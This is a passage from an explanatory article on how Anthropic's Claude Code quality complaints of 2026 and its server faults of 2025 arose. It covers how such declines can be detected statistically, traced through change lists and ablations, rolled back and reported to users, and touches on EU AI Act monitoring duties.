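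Together, these faults looked like a general decline. Lower effort harmed people who kept the default, the lost reasoning harmed those who returned to old sessions, and the length limit came later and also applied to a new model. From 26 March to 7 April, someone could raise the effort setting, still get forgetful replies because of the bug, and conclude that effort had nothing to do with the problem. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports a Microsoft research manager's complaint that Claude Code was sloppy and repeated its mistakes even at maximum effort. The bug could explain some of this, but nobody has confirmed it.

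People who used the same models through Anthropic's API did not have these problems. The models had not changed, so an outside test for silent updates to the API would have found nothing wrong.

### Why Anthropic missed them

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code every day. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and few tests include a wait that long. Such sessions are normal for some users. Willison had 11 open when he wrote about the report, and estimated that he spends more time on them than on new ones.

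Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One, run only for staff, changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers didn't see it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from one bug that Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

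Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks and found no deterioration. During the investigation, it ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each. In one evaluation, the length limit lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic does not say how large that evaluation was or how many it ran, so the drop could be partly due to chance, although seeing the same drop in two models makes this less likely. A team needs about 1,400 items for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop if 16% of items flip, according to the earlier formula for comparing versions.

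### The server faults of 2025

In a similar investigation seven months earlier, Anthropic traced complaints from August and September 2025 to three faults in the systems that run its models.

| Fault | Dates | Effect | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From 5 August, fix began 4 September | Short conversations went to servers configured for very long ones | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
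| Compiler bug | From 25 or 26 August, last rollback 12 September | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The misrouting initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one misrouted message.

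A fault in a small share of requests can reach a large share of users because people send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). But after one message went to the wrong server, the next ones in the conversation usually did too. Some people therefore had repeated trouble while others had none, which made their reports seem contradictory.

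Anthropic was slow to find these faults for several reasons. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its servers.

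### Listing every change

A team should keep a single dated list of everything that could affect replies or how people perceive them, including experiments, server changes and usage limits. Release notes, like those Anthropic publishes for each version of Claude Code, are a good start but don't cover all of these. For Claude Code in 2026, a list compiled from Anthropic's account, VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026) and posts by Anthropic's staff and users would include more than the three faults.

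| Date in 2026 | Change | What users might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Opus 4.6 begins to decide for itself how long to reason | Little reasoning on some turns |
| 3 or 4 March | Default effort falls to medium | Weaker work on hard tasks |
| 5–12 March | Claude Code stops displaying reasoning (dates from one user's logs) | Claude seems to think less |
| 6 March | The cache expires sooner for some requests | Usage limits may arrive sooner |
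| 26 March | Session limits run out faster at busy hours | Usage limits arrive sooner |
| 26 March | The bug starts to erase reasoning | Forgetful replies, and usage limits arrive sooner |
| 7 April | Default effort returns to high | Better but slower work |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the bug | Fewer forgetful replies |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 arrives, with the length limit | Different style, worse code |
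| 20 April | Anthropic removes the length limit | Longer replies, better code |

For each change, the team should write down which users it could affect, since that predicts where complaints should appear. Two changes on 26 March could each make people reach their limits sooner. One of them, stricter session limits, applied only on weekdays from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, and not to Team or Enterprise customers. If an Enterprise customer's limit started running out on Sundays, the new session limits can't be the reason.

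The dates also need checking against what each group of users received. VentureBeat found that the release notes for 7 April listed the return to high effort only for certain groups, such as Team and Enterprise customers and people with API keys. Individual subscribers may have received it later.

### Dividing up the complaints

Complaints are much more useful when the team sorts them by software version, model, settings, customer type and session type. Suppose that one in ten sessions resumes after a long break, and a bug raises the failure rate in those sessions from 10% to 25%. If nothing else changes, the overall rate rises from 10% to only 11.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the team would need about 6,700 sessions from before the bug and as many from after it. If it looked only at resumed sessions, it would need about 100 from each period.

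Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, used this method on one user's complaint. Posting as bcherny, he said he had read five transcripts and confirmed that every request used high effort, which ruled out the lower default effort as the cause. The turns where Claude invented facts contained no reasoning, while those with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking, the feature that lets the model decide how long to reason. Comparing turns from one user's sessions is a sensible way to avoid most differences between users, but five transcripts can't show that the missing reasoning caused the errors. Adaptive thinking isn't among the three causes in Anthropic's April report, so the report may not explain every complaint.

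### Changes in users and changes in the system

Claude's users were changing in the same weeks. Nolan reports that many people switched from ChatGPT and other chatbots after a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Some complaints could have come from new users with different expectations, or from existing users attempting harder work.

The most detailed outside analysis has this problem. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reports Claude's own analysis of 6,852 session files from one user. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed an analysis with the same totals on GitHub. Claude counted how many files it had read for each edit it made, on the theory that a careful programmer reads first. The ratio fell from 6.6 before 13 February to 2.8 over the next three weeks and 2.0 in mid-March.

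Much of this decline came before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Adaptive thinking could account for some of it, but the largest weekly fall, from 21.8 to 6.3, came before that change as well. The early figures also rest on little data, about 1,200 edits in the "good" period compared with 15,000 in the "degraded" one. Meanwhile, the user began running five to ten or more sessions at once, across ten projects, up from one to three sessions. The logs are good evidence that Claude behaved differently in this user's work, but they can't show how much of the difference came from Anthropic's changes.

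Cherny, posting again as bcherny, disputed another part of the analysis. He said that hiding the reasoning from the screen did not reduce the amount of reasoning, and that the missing text in the saved transcripts had probably misled Claude when it analysed them.

A score can also drop because the test changed. When Opus 4.6 fell from 83.3% to 68.3% on BridgeMind's benchmark, the company called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft noted that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be noise.

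A team with access to its own system has better ways to separate the two kinds of change:

- **Keep the conversations fixed.** The team sends the same stored conversations through the released product every day. If the results get worse and stay worse, the system or the grader must have changed.
- **Keep the system fixed.** The team runs an old version on copies of recent conversations. If the old version also does worse than it used to, people are probably asking for harder things.
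- **Compare users whom the change could and couldn't reach.** Suppose new users arrive at the same time as the bug. Failures rise from 10% to 28% in resumed sessions and from 10% to 13% in uninterrupted ones. The bug can't explain the 3-point rise in uninterrupted sessions, so the team subtracts it and attributes the other 15 points to the bug.

The last comparison assumes that the new users would have affected both kinds of session equally. That may be wrong if, for example, newcomers rarely return to an old session. The team can check by comparing only people who used the product both before and after the change. These steps also give the team the numbers to split a rise in failures into the parts due to users, the model and the interaction between them.

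### Changing one part at a time

To confirm a suspected cause, the team replays the same conversations with one part of the system changed. When the team removes that part, as Anthropic did with lines of its system prompt, the test is called an ablation. Each version of the system should answer every conversation several times.

If the list of changes is long, the team can test the system as it was after half of them. If the failure appears, the cause is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. Repeating this finds the cause among 32 changes in five tests. The method assumes that one change introduced the failure and no later change hid it.

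Parts can also interact. Anthropic found that the length limit did harm when combined with other prompt edits, though it doesn't give separate scores for each edit. The following invented scores show how a test of the limit could miss such an interaction.

| Share of tasks that succeed | Without the length limit | With the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 80% | 79% |
| Prompt with the other edits | 80% | 76% |

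The team should test each suspect change in both directions, adding it to the last good version and removing it from the faulty one. Adding the limit to the old prompt lowers the score by 1 point, so the team might approve the change if it ran only that test, but removing the limit from the new prompt raises the score by 4 points.

A fix for one fault can also hide another. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround because its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, they removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed a compiler bug that the workaround had been hiding. The bug appeared only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. If a replay on a test server doesn't reproduce a failure, the team should try again on the servers and software that handle users' requests.

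### Rolling back and testing the repair

A team can roll back a change that may have caused a fault before it fully understands the fault. In September 2025, Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change from that model anyway. This is sensible when the old version is safe and the change brought little benefit. Reversing one setting or line of the prompt is often enough, but OpenAI had to withdraw a whole model to undo its GPT‑4o update.

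The rollback also tests the diagnosis. If the bug caused the forgetful replies, these replies should become less common in resumed sessions and stay about the same elsewhere. To be more certain, the team can restore the old version for a random half of the affected users first, unless the failure is dangerous.

The team then has to check what users receive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who said that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic announced their removal. These may have been different instructions, but examining the released prompt would show whether they were.

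Each repair should add a permanent test. For the lost reasoning, the test would resume a session after more than an hour, continue for several turns and check that Claude can still explain why it made an earlier decision. It should run on the public version, including any experiments enabled for users but excluding those limited to staff. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

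Anthropic also promised in 2025 to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Yet in 2026, neither its evaluations nor its own use of Claude Code reproduced the complaints at first. The new faults were in Claude Code, not in the servers behind it, so better tests of the servers would not necessarily have caught them. Anthropic has now promised that more staff will use the exact public version, that it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and that it will run longer trials and gradual releases for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. These measures address the causes of the 2026 faults more directly, but Anthropic has not published evidence of how well they work.

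### Telling users

People need to know about a fault while it is happening so they can change a setting, switch tools or check their work. A developer who has already accepted code from a faulty session can review it only if they know which sessions to suspect. InfoQ quotes a user who points out that, in an automated process, a drop in quality can go unnoticed until three tasks later.

Anthropic announced Claude Code's lower effort setting in a pop-up and in its release notes, so it was not silent for the whole seven weeks in which LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) says it "silently degraded" the product. But its full explanation did not appear until seven weeks after the first change, and some people missed the announcement. One user replied to Cherny that he learned of the change only when quality "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of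 work.

Anthropic's delay after finding the bug is harder to defend. It fixed the bug on 10 April but published its report only 13 days later. On 11 April, according to VentureBeat, an Anthropic employee said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about declining quality. A short notice about resumed sessions would have helped users more than this denial did.

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some users say they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier replies, and that others doubt it has fixed everything. Many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude worse to save it. Anthropic denies that it deliberately degrades its models. Lower effort and shorter histories do use less computing power, but that doesn't show that Anthropic made those changes to save it, and outsiders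 can't check.

A company that hesitates to speak early because its first explanation could be wrong can publish what it knows and update it later, as Anthropic did. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public notices, Anthropic described two bugs on 9 September and said that it was still investigating. Three days later, it added another model to the list of those affected, and on 17 September it published the full report. The 9 September notice came five weeks after the misrouting began, but users didn't have to wait for the investigation to finish.

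A useful notice gives the dates, the versions and settings involved, the symptoms, what users can do in the meantime, and which work they should check. The team can publish one as soon as it has confirmed that people are getting worse replies, even if it doesn't yet know why.

### Legal duties

The NIST report on monitoring, by Rao and colleagues, describes problems that participants raised at three workshops in 2025 and that the researchers found in 87 papers, but it sets no legal duties. Anthropic ran into two of these problems. It had trouble telling a real decline from normal variation in users' feedback, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could examine. Workshop participants also said that it was unclear where to report a model's bad behaviour and that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

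Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* notes that the EU's AI Act includes binding rules on monitoring after release. Under Article 72, these rules apply to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, and not to every chatbot. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

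Article 55 separately requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or serious damage to property. A chatbot writing worse code for a few weeks would probably not qualify, and neither article requires a company to tell ordinary users that its chatbot's replies have got worse.
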